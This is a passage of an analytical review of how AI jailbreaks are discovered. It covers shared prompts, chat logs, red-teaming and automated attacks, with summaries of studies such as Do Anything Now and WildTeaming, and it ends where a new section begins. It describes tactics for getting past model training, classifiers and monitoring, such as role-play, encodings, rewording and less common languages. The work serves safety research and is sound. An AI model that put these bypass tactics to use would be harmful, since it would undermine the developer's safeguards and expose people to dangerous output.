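# How jailbreaks are found: observing users, expert red-teaming and automated attack

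## What a jailbreak is and who looks for one

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce output that its safeguards should block. The term comes from smartphones, whose owners "jailbreak" them to run software the manufacturer does not allow. In AI, it applies mostly to chat models. These are large language models, built from huge amounts of text, that a developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. They learn many things that the developer does not want them to share, such as how to write malicious software, and the safeguards are meant to stop them from sharing these things.

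Researchers look for jailbreaks so that developers can fix weaknesses before someone uses them to do harm, and to judge how much to trust the safeguards. Some researchers study what users have already tried. Others recruit skilled attackers or write software that searches for attacks automatically. If these methods find different weaknesses, a developer who relies on only one will miss those that only the others can find.

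### How developers protect a chat model

One layer of protection is inside the model. After the initial training on text, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. This gives the model a strong tendency to do so but doesn't guarantee it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes two ways this training can fail. Sometimes a request brings the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse, and the model follows the instructions. Other times the request is in a form that the safety training didn't cover but the model can still process, such as a less common language. Getting past this layer only gets the model to answer the request.

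Many developers add classifiers, which are smaller, separate AI systems that check the user's request, the model's answer or both, and stop the exchange if it looks harmful. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. To get past a classifier, an attacker needs text that looks harmless to it but that the model can still understand. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that the attacker and the model may converse in a language or an encoding that the weaker classifier cannot follow.

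A classifier also needs a line between harmful and harmless requests, and where that line sits affects what counts as bypassing it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests to its Claude Fable 5 model that are probably benign, and calls this band the safety margin. At launch, the margin in biology was so wide that Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that a day after release, asking "What is protein?" sent the user to a less capable model. A user who reworded that question so that Fable 5 answered it would have bypassed a safeguard without obtaining anything dangerous.

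Monitoring happens after the model has answered. Developers log conversations, run slower and more powerful classifiers over them, ban accounts and fix the weaknesses they find. A person can therefore get past the model and its real-time classifiers, receive an answer, and lose the account the next day. Monitoring gives more protection when the person needs many answers. In a report on the stricter set of safeguards it calls ASL-3, Anthropic expected the attackers it had in mind to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, which leaves time for a ban. To defeat monitoring, such an attacker has to go unnoticed for that long or get the answers before being banned.

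Security specialists call the combination "defense in depth". Every layer lets some attacks through, but an attacker has to get past all of them. This works only while the developer runs the model on its own machines. AISI notes that if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), users can disable the classifiers and cheaply remove the trained refusals. The layers also complicate research, because a study that attacks the bare model and a study that attacks the finished product test different things, even if both name the same model.

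### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and how far each jailbreak reaches

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, that makes the model act against its user's intent. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an email that contains a hidden line telling the assistant to recommend a brand of umbrella. The attack deceives the user, who did nothing unusual. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to break the developer's rules.

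*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as successive steps that can occur in one attack. The injection puts the attacker's instructions in front of the model, and a jailbreak within the injected text then gets the model to do something it would normally refuse.

Writers use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) classes jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, while NIST uses "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by the user and "indirect" for those by a third party. Anyone comparing published figures therefore has to check who the attacker was.

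A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked requests, so the attacker does not have to start again with each question. Definitions of "universal" vary slightly. Anthropic has required detailed and accurate answers to most questions within a domain, while AISI describes attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. By its own definition, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested when it published its report. Finding them does not always take rare skill. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

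NIST uses "transferable", not "universal", for a technique that carries over from one model to another.

### The parts of an attack

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, reduce a jailbreak to a short formula. Start with a harmful prompt P that the model M would refuse. The attacker changes it by some transformation T and sends T(P) instead. The model returns the response M(T(P)). The jailbreak has succeeded if

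Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true,

that is, if a judge who compares the response with the original request P decides that the response fulfils it. The judge does not use the altered prompt, because the alteration may have disguised what the attacker wanted.

In an invented example, a company runs a cooking assistant and forbids it to give dessert recipes. The assistant is the *target model*, meaning the model under attack. A user asks for a cheesecake recipe and is refused, then asks the assistant to play a pastry chef on her first day at work. Role-play is a *tactic*, a general idea that thousands of differently worded prompts can share. The distinction between tactic and prompt matters when counting, because a hundred new prompts may contain no new tactic. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts tactics into seven families by how they work, including impersonation and fiction, persuasion, and encoding.

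Someone then has to decide whether the reply was a dessert recipe. This *judge* can be a person or a program. A crude program that looks for the word "sugar" would count a glazed ham as a success and miss a cake sweetened with honey. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers want to know whether a response actually breaks the rules, and that the judge's verdict is often a highly imperfect substitute for the true answer.

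Suppose a tester picks 20 desserts and allows five messages for each. The *query budget*, the number of times the attacker may query the target model, is then five per dessert. Of the 100 messages, ten succeed, each on a different dessert. The *attack success rate* is 10% if the tester counts messages and 50% if the tester counts desserts obtained at least once. Both figures are correct, but a larger budget would probably raise the second, which is one of several ways success rates can mislead.

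Now the company adds a filter that blocks any message containing "dessert" or "cake". Almost all of the tester's old prompts fail, so the assistant looks repaired, even though the filter only checks for two words. A tester who notices the pattern and asks what goes well with afternoon coffee is making an *adaptive attack*, one that the attacker revises in response to the defence.

### Who looks for jailbreaks

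User observation means studying the jailbreaks that people attempt of their own accord. Researchers gather prompts that users have shared online, read chat logs, or question users through surveys and interviews. *JailMeter* (2026), a framework for evaluating attacks, includes, for example, a set of handwritten prompts that earlier researchers had collected from several public platforms. People tend to post prompts that worked or amused them, so shared prompts reflect ordinary use less closely than chat logs do.

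In expert red-teaming, skilled people are recruited or rewarded to attack a model and find its weaknesses. (A "red team" was originally the side that plays the enemy in a military or security exercise.) Some are staff or contractors, and others report what they find through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for reported weaknesses. The effort experts need can also be used to measure how well a system resists attack. AISI compared two systems released six months apart. On the earlier one, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. Because experts broke both systems, recording only success or failure would have missed the improvement.

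In automated red-teaming, software generates attacks, scores them and refines them. In a common arrangement that NIST describes, one language model writes the attacks, the target model responds, and a judge model scores the response, so no person needs to revise the prompts. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes other programs that search over tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes, and tend to produce less natural text. Some of these searches need white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal numbers. Black-box attacks need only the ability to send a message and read the reply, which any customer has.

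Human and automated attacks overlap more than their names suggest. Xu and colleagues found that most published attacks still rely heavily on strategies that people devised, which software rewords or combines.

Public competitions, in which anyone may attack a model for prizes or points, fall between user observation and expert red-teaming. Like ordinary users, the entrants select themselves, vary widely in skill and bring their own ideas. But the organiser chooses the target and the forbidden outputs, and the prize gives people a reason to keep trying long after an ordinary user would have given up. Competition results are therefore better evidence of what a motivated crowd can do than of what the same people would type in everyday use.

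### What to ask of each method

Four criteria help to compare the methods. *Coverage* is the range of weaknesses that a method can reach, which depends on where people look as well as how. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI described how a model may appear robust in its system card, the safety document released with it, while users quickly post toxic output from it. Developers had focused on a subset of dangerous requests, and others remained much easier to unlock.

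*Realism* is whether people would actually try the attack. A plea set inside a story easily meets this criterion, but nobody types a string of apparently random characters by chance. Realism also depends on who the attacker is. A bored teenager won't try the same things as a criminal group with a month to spare, though either can copy a prompt that somebody else has published. A draft severity scale from Anthropic covers part of this by rating how easily an attacker could obtain a technique and how much effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack.

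*Cost* includes expert hours, prize money, computing and paid queries to the target model. *Reproducibility* is whether another team can repeat the work and get the same result. A saved list of prompts is much easier to run again than an expert's hunch. *The Promptware Kill Chain* observes, however, that any particular jailbreak becomes less effective as vendors update their models and filters, so even a saved list is useful against a commercial service only for a limited time. Xu and colleagues note that the computing and query costs of the more advanced automated attacks also limit how far others can reproduce them.

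The criteria reflect two questions that are easy to confuse: how often users encounter a weakness, and whether any weakness exists for a determined attacker to find.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. An assistant handles 10 million chats and has two flaws. Users run into flaw A in 1 of every 10,000 chats. No user ever encounters flaw B, but an automated search finds it after 800 queries. Someone who read all 10 million chats would see flaw A 1,000 times and have no reason to suspect flaw B. In a random sample of 10,000 chats, they would see flaw A once on average, and would have roughly a 37% chance of not seeing it at all. The search doesn't measure how common either flaw is, and it may miss flaw A if its designers never thought to test the kind of chat where it occurs.

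Which flaw deserves attention first depends on what it lets users get from the model. If both produce rude jokes, flaw A is the bigger problem, with a thousand cases in the logs to flaw B's zero. If flaw B is a universal jailbreak for questions about weapons, it matters even with no cases in the logs, because one attacker willing to make 800 queries is enough to find it. The count may also rise, since anyone who finds flaw B can post it, and other users can then use it without searching.

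A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds something. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck" can do. If the search in the example had stopped at 700 queries, it would have found nothing, even though flaw B was there.

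## Jailbreaks found in shared prompts and chat logs

### Prompts that people publish

An easy way to find jailbreaks is to collect the ones that people have already published. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this for the first year of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. They gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Of the prompts, 1,405 (about 9%) were jailbreaks. The paper's title comes from the best-known jailbreak, in which the user asks the model to play a character who can "do anything now" and has no rules.

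The researchers relied largely on users' own labels. They counted a prompt as a jailbreak if the person posting it had tagged it as one, or if it appeared on a forum or site devoted to jailbreaks. Two of the researchers then reviewed the extracted prompts. As a check, three people labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. This shows that people can recognise an attempted jailbreak, but not that the attempt works.

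Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 posted only one. Another 28 kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most prolific account posted 36 over 250 days, switching from GPT-3.5 (the model originally behind ChatGPT) to newer models as they appeared. These few people resemble unpaid expert red-teamers more than ordinary users.

Shen and colleagues compared the wording of every pair of prompts, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find clusters of linked prompts. They found 131, which they call communities. About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts, and these small communities lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger ones lasted 208 days on average and spread across seven sources. Because the links depend on wording, a community groups prompts with copied and edited text rather than prompts that share a tactic. Two role-play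 prompts in different words can fall into different communities, while a single prompt in the "Advanced" community may combine a claim to special privileges, a deception about what the model knows and an order never to decline. The number of communities therefore doesn't measure how many weaknesses the model has.

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. One community's prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Its members had asked one another not to post them publicly, to avoid detection, so a researcher who watched only public forums would have missed them during that time.

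### Whether the published prompts worked

Shen and colleagues then chose five prompts from each of the 11 larger communities. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's rules forbade, such as malware, fraud and legal opinions. They asked each question five times with each prompt, which produced 107,250 samples for each of the six models they tested. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question. For example, if the question asked how to build malware, a reply that only explained what malware is counted as a failure.

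On GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. GPT-4 did no better. However, GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions when the researchers asked them directly, so the rise over that baseline is a better measure of what a jailbreak contributes. For fraud, the rate rose from 0.7% without a jailbreak to 63.2% with one. For political lobbying, it fell from 96.7% to 89.6%, mainly because some of the prompts suited the question so badly that they caused a refusal. Shen and colleagues name political lobbying as the most vulnerable category across the six models, but GPT-3.5 had almost no safeguard there to bypass.

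The researchers also tested 129 prompts from the smaller communities and found them about as effective as the famous ones, with an average success rate of 64.4% on GPT-3.5. Sixteen of the 129 succeeded more than 95% of the time. A developer who fixes only the well-known jailbreaks leaves these working.

Repeating the tests on later versions of GPT-3.5 showed how quickly a collection of prompts goes out of date. The average success rate for the larger communities was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. The November model still answered about 41% of the questions when asked directly, so it hadn't become stricter about the questions themselves. With the old prompts attached, it even refused to add one and one. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the prompts. The tactics behind the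 prompts still worked, however, because small changes in wording could get past the safeguard. These changes raised the success rate of the best prompt from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%.

### How shared jailbreaks change over time

A detector trained on last month's jailbreaks may miss next month's if old prompts stop working and new ones replace them. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime* with data from JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted jailbreaks up or down. They recovered 188 archived copies of the site from February to December 2023. They then removed prompts that needed several messages or had no slot for a harmful request, which left 76 distinct jailbreaks.

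The archive shows how many votes each prompt had, not how often anyone used it, so the researchers had to model use. They imagined two kinds of user. A novice picks whatever is well known, and an experienced user follows whatever is currently gaining attention. On a given day, the probability that a user picks jailbreak i is

P(i) = w(i) / (w(1) + … + w(m)),

where m is the number of jailbreaks on the site. For a novice, the weight w(i) is the prompt's net votes, meaning upvotes minus downvotes. For an experienced user, it is the rate at which those net votes are growing. Negative values count as zero.

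Suppose the site lists only two prompts. Prompt A has 300 net votes and gains one a day, while prompt B has 20 and gains nine a day. A novice chooses in proportion to total votes, so picks A with probability 300/320, or about 94%. An experienced user chooses in proportion to daily gains, so picks B with probability 9/10. The researchers drew ten jailbreaks for each day, choosing between the two kinds of user with equal probability, which gave them 3,000 timestamped examples. This is a plausible account of how users' attention shifts between prompts, but nobody observed these users, and someone may vote for a prompt just as easily because it amused them as because they used it.

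They added about 900 jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' data, which they first had to relabel. They wanted universal jailbreaks, which work with any harmful request, and only about a third of the distinct entries qualified. Almost four in ten were role-play scenarios written for a single purpose, often to obtain explicit stories. These are still jailbreaks in the narrow sense and are relevant to a developer studying what users do, but not to one concerned only with universal jailbreaks.

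Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then retrained a detector every week on its own past classifications, with no new human labels. At a setting that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the fixed one. Human labels gave no further improvement.

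They conclude that universal jailbreaks change slowly enough for a detector to keep up, but part of that slowness comes from their method. Most of the examples combine the same 76 prompts with different requests, and the simulated novices keep choosing older, popular prompts because net votes accumulate. They also assume that attackers don't know about the detector and don't adapt to it.

In a smaller test in the same paper, the researchers gave the retrained detector attacks from two automated methods, AutoDAN and GCG, which were absent from its training data. Among the attacks that had produced harmful output, it caught 10% of AutoDAN's and 14% of GCG's. The detector had learned from prompts that people shared, and it missed most of the attacks these programs produced. A second system caught 51% and 79% because it tested what a prompt did, regardless of how it looked. It replaced the request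 in a suspicious prompt with ten other harmful requests and checked whether a model answered them.

### Logs of people whom nobody asked to attack

Chat logs contain the prompts that people think worth sharing, but also failures, abandoned attempts and everything typed by people who have never heard of jailbreaking. Most of the research uses two large public logs. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected a million conversations from about 210,000 internet addresses between April and August 2023. They came from a free website that its researchers ran, where visitors could chat with any of 25 models or compare two side by side. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected slightly more than a million conversations from about 205,000 addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. It offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site where developers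 share AI models, to anyone who agreed to have their chats published.

Zhao and colleagues found that much of the jailbreaking in the WildChat log came from users pasting in, word for word, prompts that were circulating online. The seven most prominent prompts appear 9,845 times, and a small number of users account for many of these. The most frequent prompt, which asks for erotic fiction, was used 3,903 times by only 211 users, or about 18 times each on average. More users (531) tried "Do Anything Now", but it succeeded in only 16% of its uses, compared with 62% for the erotic fiction prompt.

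That gap may have more to do with how success was measured than with the prompts. Zhao and colleagues counted a success when at least one of two toxicity classifiers flagged the reply. Erotic fiction is close to what such classifiers are built to flag, but they may miss a calm answer to a forbidden question. At least one classifier flagged 10.5% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.7%. When the researchers checked messages that only one had flagged, most were toxic, so each classifier was missing many toxic messages.

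In the other log, Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempted jailbreak if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged any of the user's messages, and as a successful one if the tool flagged any of the model's replies. Of 7,304 conversations with GPT-4, 368 were attempts and 109 were successes. For Claude 2, the figures were 78 and 18. Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, had 15,925 attempts and 13,463 successes. Vicuna was an open model without safety training, so in many of these "successes" the user asked for something crude and the model wrote it, with no safeguard to bypass. The log contains a million conversations but only 446 attempts on GPT-4 and Claude 2 combined.

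The flagged content in both logs is also narrow in subject. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user messages that the moderation tool flagged were sexual. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the tool flagged 54,427 conversations, about 62% of them for sexual content. The five categories that Zheng and colleagues report (sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm) do not cover malware or fraud, so the tool could not have measured how many people attempted either.

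### Tactics mined from the logs

Counting prompts doesn't show whether users have ideas that researchers lack. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) investigated this by looking for jailbreak tactics in the two logs. Their method, WildTeaming, extracts the tactics and then has a language model recombine them into new attacks.

The researchers began with every single-message conversation in which the moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the reply. A flagged prompt may be a bare request with no jailbreak in it. To remove those, they sent each prompt to a model with only light safety training and kept it if the model gave a harmful answer, assuming that even this model would refuse an undisguised request. About 16,850 prompts remained.

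Next, they read about 200 of the prompts by hand and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then processed the full set, starting from this list. For each prompt, it extracted the plain request underneath, marked the passages where the user had applied a known tactic, and named and defined any tactic not yet on the list. For example, a user of the cooking assistant might ask for a comic speech by a retired pastry chef that includes her cheesecake recipe and opens with a health warning. The plain request is the recipe, and the tactics are fiction, humour and a disclaimer.

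GPT-4 returned 105,438 instances of tactics. Many were the same idea under different names, so the researchers converted the definitions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They then merged the tactics whose embeddings were close enough, which left 5,688 clusters. They say several of these tactics had not been systematically documented before, including prefacing harmful content with a content warning, hiding harm in humour, and assigning blame for non-compliance.

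It is harder to establish how many of the 5,688 clusters were new. Jiang and colleagues call all of them novel in their abstract, but their main results do not count the clusters absent from earlier work. Instead, they compare totals after running the same extraction on prompts from other sources. These include the Do Anything Now collection; the output of PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model revises prompts against another; and HH-RLHF, safety data that Anthropic collected from recruited workers.

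| Source of prompts | Prompts examined | Distinct clusters of tactics | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two chat logs | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.26 |
| Do Anything Now collection | 666 | 510 | 6.57 |
| PAIR | 400 | 162 | 4.64 |
| HH-RLHF | 500 | 66 | 1.77 |

The logs have by far the most clusters, but they also have 25 times as many prompts as the next source listed, and more prompts almost always turn up more tactics. Per prompt, the Do Anything Now collection has about 0.77 new clusters, PAIR 0.41 and the logs 0.34. That comparison is unfair to the logs, because early prompts from any source bring more new ideas than later ones. A fair test would count the clusters in equal-sized samples from each source.

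The last column depends much less on sample size. Prompts from the logs combine more tactics than PAIR's and far more than the recruited workers', but slightly fewer than the prompts people publish. Users therefore seem to combine tactics in a way that the automated methods of the time did not. The table provides little evidence about expert red-teamers, since none of its sources is an expert team's work.

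The two logs also differ from each other. Jiang and colleagues found 2,526 clusters in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 3,903 in WildChat. If the same clusters underlie these counts and the combined total of 5,688, only about 740 occur in both logs. Users may be so inventive that neither log comes near to capturing all their tactics, or the clustering may be too fine and split one idea into several entries. The total depends heavily on the threshold for merging clusters. A looser threshold would produce fewer, broader tactics, and *Guarding the Guardrails* uses only seven families. The total is best read as a measure of variety at one level of detail.

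### Turning users' tactics into new attacks

A stronger test of the mined tactics is whether they help to break models. For each harmful request, WildTeaming picks tactics at random and has a language model rewrite the request with them. Two classifiers then discard rewrites that have drifted off the subject or become harmless. Jiang and colleagues tried this on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of test requests with its own automated judge, and compared it with PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG.

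Users' tactics gave WildTeaming almost no advantage over PAIR in finding one successful attack per request, which is all a developer needs to learn whether a model can be broken. On GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded for 79.9% of requests and PAIR for 78.6%. On Vicuna-7B, PAIR was slightly ahead, at 94.3% to 93.1%.

The methods differed in how many *different* attacks they could find. Jiang and colleagues gave each method 30 tries per request. Let A(i) be the share of requests for which it found at least i successful attacks, all clearly different in meaning. Their diversity score is the average over one to five attacks:

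D = (A(1) + A(2) + A(3) + A(4) + A(5)) / 5.

A method that finds exactly one attack for each request scores (100 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 20%. AutoDAN scored almost exactly this, because its successful prompts were near-copies of one another. WildTeaming scored 88.1% on Vicuna-7B and 60.1% on GPT-4, while PAIR scored 59.5% and 44.9%. WildTeaming's successful attacks on GPT-4 also covered 39 clusters of tactics, compared with 29 for PAIR. The researchers left GCG out of this comparison because it would have needed about 15 hours per request on a powerful processor.

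The abstract claims "up to 4.6x more" diverse and successful attacks than earlier methods. On the averaged score, the method does at most about 1.5 times as well as PAIR. Its lead grows as more attacks are required, so an "up to" figure can be far above the average. The average more fairly describes what a tester would gain.

WildTeaming's extra diversity can't be credited to users alone. Its tactics come from a different source than PAIR's, but it also samples them at random, which favours variety, while PAIR keeps revising a prompt in response to the target model's replies. The main ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, cover the two filters and a tactic that the researchers included in every attack. They don't replace users' tactics with, say, ones GPT-4 made up, so it's unclear how much of the extra diversity came from users and how much from random mixing.

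Training results also suggest that the tactics are useful. Jiang and colleagues used WildTeaming to build WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 requests and responses, and trained a small model on a sample of it. "Do Anything Now" prompts succeeded against this model 14.0% of the time, compared with 49.7% for a similar model with its original training data. For attacks generated by WildTeaming, the success rate was 1.7%, compared with 60.4%. The training therefore helped the model resist prompts from other sources, though it was much better at resisting the kind of attack it had trained on.

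The dataset also includes harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Without these examples in its training, the model learned to refuse requests because of their style, and it refused 54.4% of the harmless ones written this way, compared with 1.6% when the examples were included.

These experiments provide the most direct evidence so far of what ordinary users reveal that other methods had missed. Users supplied tactics that nobody had catalogued and combined more tactics in each prompt than automated attackers did. When a model recombined those tactics, it found more ways to get the same harmful answers, but it succeeded on few requests where PAIR had failed.

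### Whether users' jailbreaks are complex

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examines whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary chat, and comes to a conclusion that sounds very different. Its dataset contains 2.2 million conversations, nearly 90% of them from the two logs above. The rest came from a crowdsourced dataset, a site where people shared their chats, and two red-teaming events at the hacker convention DEF CON. The researchers scored a sample of about 104,000 conversations on 12 measures, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how far a file-compression method could shrink the text.

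To compare groups, they used Cliff's delta. Take one conversation at random from group X and one from group Y, and compare them on some measure. Cliff's delta is

δ = P(X scores higher) − P(Y scores higher).

It is 1 if every conversation in X outscores every one in Y, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 if neither group tends to score higher. Creo and colleagues treat anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible, and their average was 0.016. If there are no ties, that means X scores higher in 50.8% of pairs and Y in 49.2%.

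This average can hide differences, because positive and negative values cancel. Successful jailbreaks were longer than normal conversations (δ = 0.20), but had a less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and scored lower on the compression measure (−0.16). Each of these effects exceeds the researchers' own threshold, but their average is only about −0.05. However, the standard deviation across all the results is only 0.085 around a mean of 0.016, so the average size of the effects, ignoring their sign, cannot be much above 0.09. Some of the 36 comparisons are between successful and failed jailbreaks, so they don't measure how jailbreaks differ from ordinary chat. Even so, most of the differences on these measures are small.

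The definition of a jailbreak is a more serious problem. Creo and colleagues sorted conversations by toxicity score, from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the assistant's text scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's did. They labelled everything else normal. They chose this rule because a user's intent is hard to infer from a log, and because they think the harm comes from the output.

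Toxicity is a poor measure of whether a model has broken its rules. Shen and colleagues scored the replies to their test prompts with the same 0.5 cut-off as Creo and colleagues, but with a different tool. More than 22% of the replies to the "Toxic" community's prompts were toxic, compared with 0.01% for the "Basic" community, which contains the original "Do Anything Now" prompt. The "Toxic" prompts scored higher because they order the model to swear. Under Creo and colleagues' rule, almost every success of "Do Anything Now", the most famous jailbreak in the literature, would count as normal conversation. So, probably, would a polite request for malware inside a story, or anything written in code or in the flat language of a chemistry manual.

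The rule also labels some chats as jailbreaks when they are not. If someone types an obscene request to Vicuna and gets an obscene reply, the rule counts this as a successful jailbreak, even though the model had no safety training to defeat. Such requests are about as complex as any other chat, so including them brings the jailbreak group's average complexity closer to that of ordinary chat, while the rule removes polite and technical attacks that might have raised it. Jailbreaks misfiled as "normal" matter less in the general logs, where they are rare. They may matter more in the DEF CON data, because the participants had come to break models and the researchers aimed to give all six datasets equal weight in the sample.

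ToxicChat, a dataset of real user conversations, has better labels because its annotators labelled toxicity and jailbreaking separately. Measuring complexity on the conversations labelled as jailbreaking would show how much the result depends on the toxicity rule. *CourtGuard* (2026), a framework for moderating model output, draws on ToxicChat but notes that the jailbreaking labels mark attempts, including ones that the model refused, and that some of the conversations have no reply.

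Other evidence suggests that jailbreaks do differ from ordinary prompts. Those in Shen and colleagues' collection were on average 1.5 times as long as the regular prompts, and Jiang and colleagues found more than six tactics in the average prompt from chat logs. None of Creo and colleagues' 12 measures counts tactics. They also can't measure the effort behind a prompt, since a short, plainly worded one may have taken a weekend to find.

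Creo and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that human ingenuity limits how complex jailbreaks get. They suggest that more complex jailbreaks may come only from academic research, which would make publishing them risky. The WildChat data suggest a simpler explanation. Many users paste in a prompt that others have found to work, so they have no reason to write a more elaborate one. The data support the modest claim that, among openly toxic conversations, attacks look much like other chat on the surface. They don't show how sophisticated a jailbreak a person could write if the easy ones stopped working.

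The finding that models became safer also relies on toxicity. In WildChat, the toxicity of replies dropped in June 2023 while users' messages stayed about as toxic. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to an update of OpenAI's models that month. But Shen and colleagues found that the June version of GPT-3.5 answered forbidden questions in jailbreak prompts almost as often as the March version. The two results are compatible if the update made the model less willing to write obscenities without making it much harder to jailbreak.

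### Who and what is missing from the data

Collections of shared prompts and chat logs are not random samples of what people do with AI models. Zhao and colleagues point out that visitors to Hugging Face mostly work with computers, that people had shared the link to their chatbot on several Reddit forums, and that a service without accounts may attract people who want to write things they would not put under their own name. This anonymity probably inflates the number of crude attempts. But a careful criminal has good reason to avoid a chatbot with a notice on its opening screen that the researchers may publish the conversation.

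The logs also cover languages unevenly. English accounts for 78% of messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 53% in WildChat. Chinese and Russian together make up another quarter of WildChat, while Spanish makes up less than 3%. NIST observes that safety training may fail to cover less common languages, so jailbreaks may be easiest in the languages with the fewest examples in the logs.

Jiang and colleagues, and Piet and colleagues, narrowed the data further by studying only attacks that fit into a single message, yet about 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn. They therefore could not find attacks in which the user leads the model step by step towards a forbidden answer.

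Starting from flagged conversations also skews the sample toward the kinds of jailbreak that the moderation tool catches. Suppose a log contains 1,000 crude jailbreaks and 1,000 polite ones, and the tool flags 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the polite ones. The researcher then sees 900 crude and 100 polite examples, and may conclude that 90% of jailbreaks are crude. Zheng and colleagues warn that the moderation tool misses many harmful conversations. They built a small test from toxic messages that an earlier version had missed. The updated tool scored 0.36 out of 1 on this test, and GPT-4 scored 0.71.

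Most real use takes place on commercial services, where outsiders can't see it. Zheng and colleagues say that companies withhold their logs for competitive reasons, and Piet and colleagues cite privacy. A company that studies its own traffic has a far larger and more representative log than outsiders have, including paying customers and business users, but which jailbreaks it finds depends on what its classifiers flag. A study of misuse based on banned users also leaves out anyone the company's monitoring missed.

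The other limitation is that the models are old. The newest conversations in the two public logs date from the spring of 2024, and three-quarters of WildChat's conversations are with versions of GPT-3.5. Developers have since put classifiers around their strongest models, so a prompt that once had to get past only the model may now have to get past the classifiers too. A success rate from 2023 is almost no guide to whether the same prompt works today. The list of tactics is probably less outdated, since rewording was enough to make many of the prompts that OpenAI had blocked work again.

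More recent figures for shared prompts are much lower. *PromptTrend* (2025), a project that tracks jailbreaks in online communities, gives success rates of 2.8% for prompts from Discord, 2.1% for those from Reddit and 1.3% for those from GitHub, a site for sharing code. Discord prompts succeeded more often against Claude models (3.9%) than against OpenAI's (1.6%). Shen and colleagues' average of 68.5% came from different prompts, questions and judging, so the difference between the two studies does not measure progress, although it is consistent with the collapse they saw on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Even a low success rate is a concern, because people can freely copy many prompts and try them all. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance, someone who tried 100 prompts would have about a 94% chance of at least one success. The true chance would be lower because prompts resemble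 one another and tend to fail together.

According to *PrompTrend*, 42.9% of the jailbreaks it tracked appeared first on Discord, where much of the conversation is invitation-only. Researchers can find only the jailbreaks that people share, so public collections miss any technique that someone discovers, uses on a commercial service and never mentions.

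## Surveys, interviews and experiments with ordinary users

Chat logs seldom include people's reasons for what they typed, and nobody can tell from them what share of all chatbot users have ever attempted a jailbreak. To study both, researchers have surveyed users, interviewed people who jailbreak models for fun, and asked volunteers to write jailbreaks under observation.

### How many people try to get past a refusal

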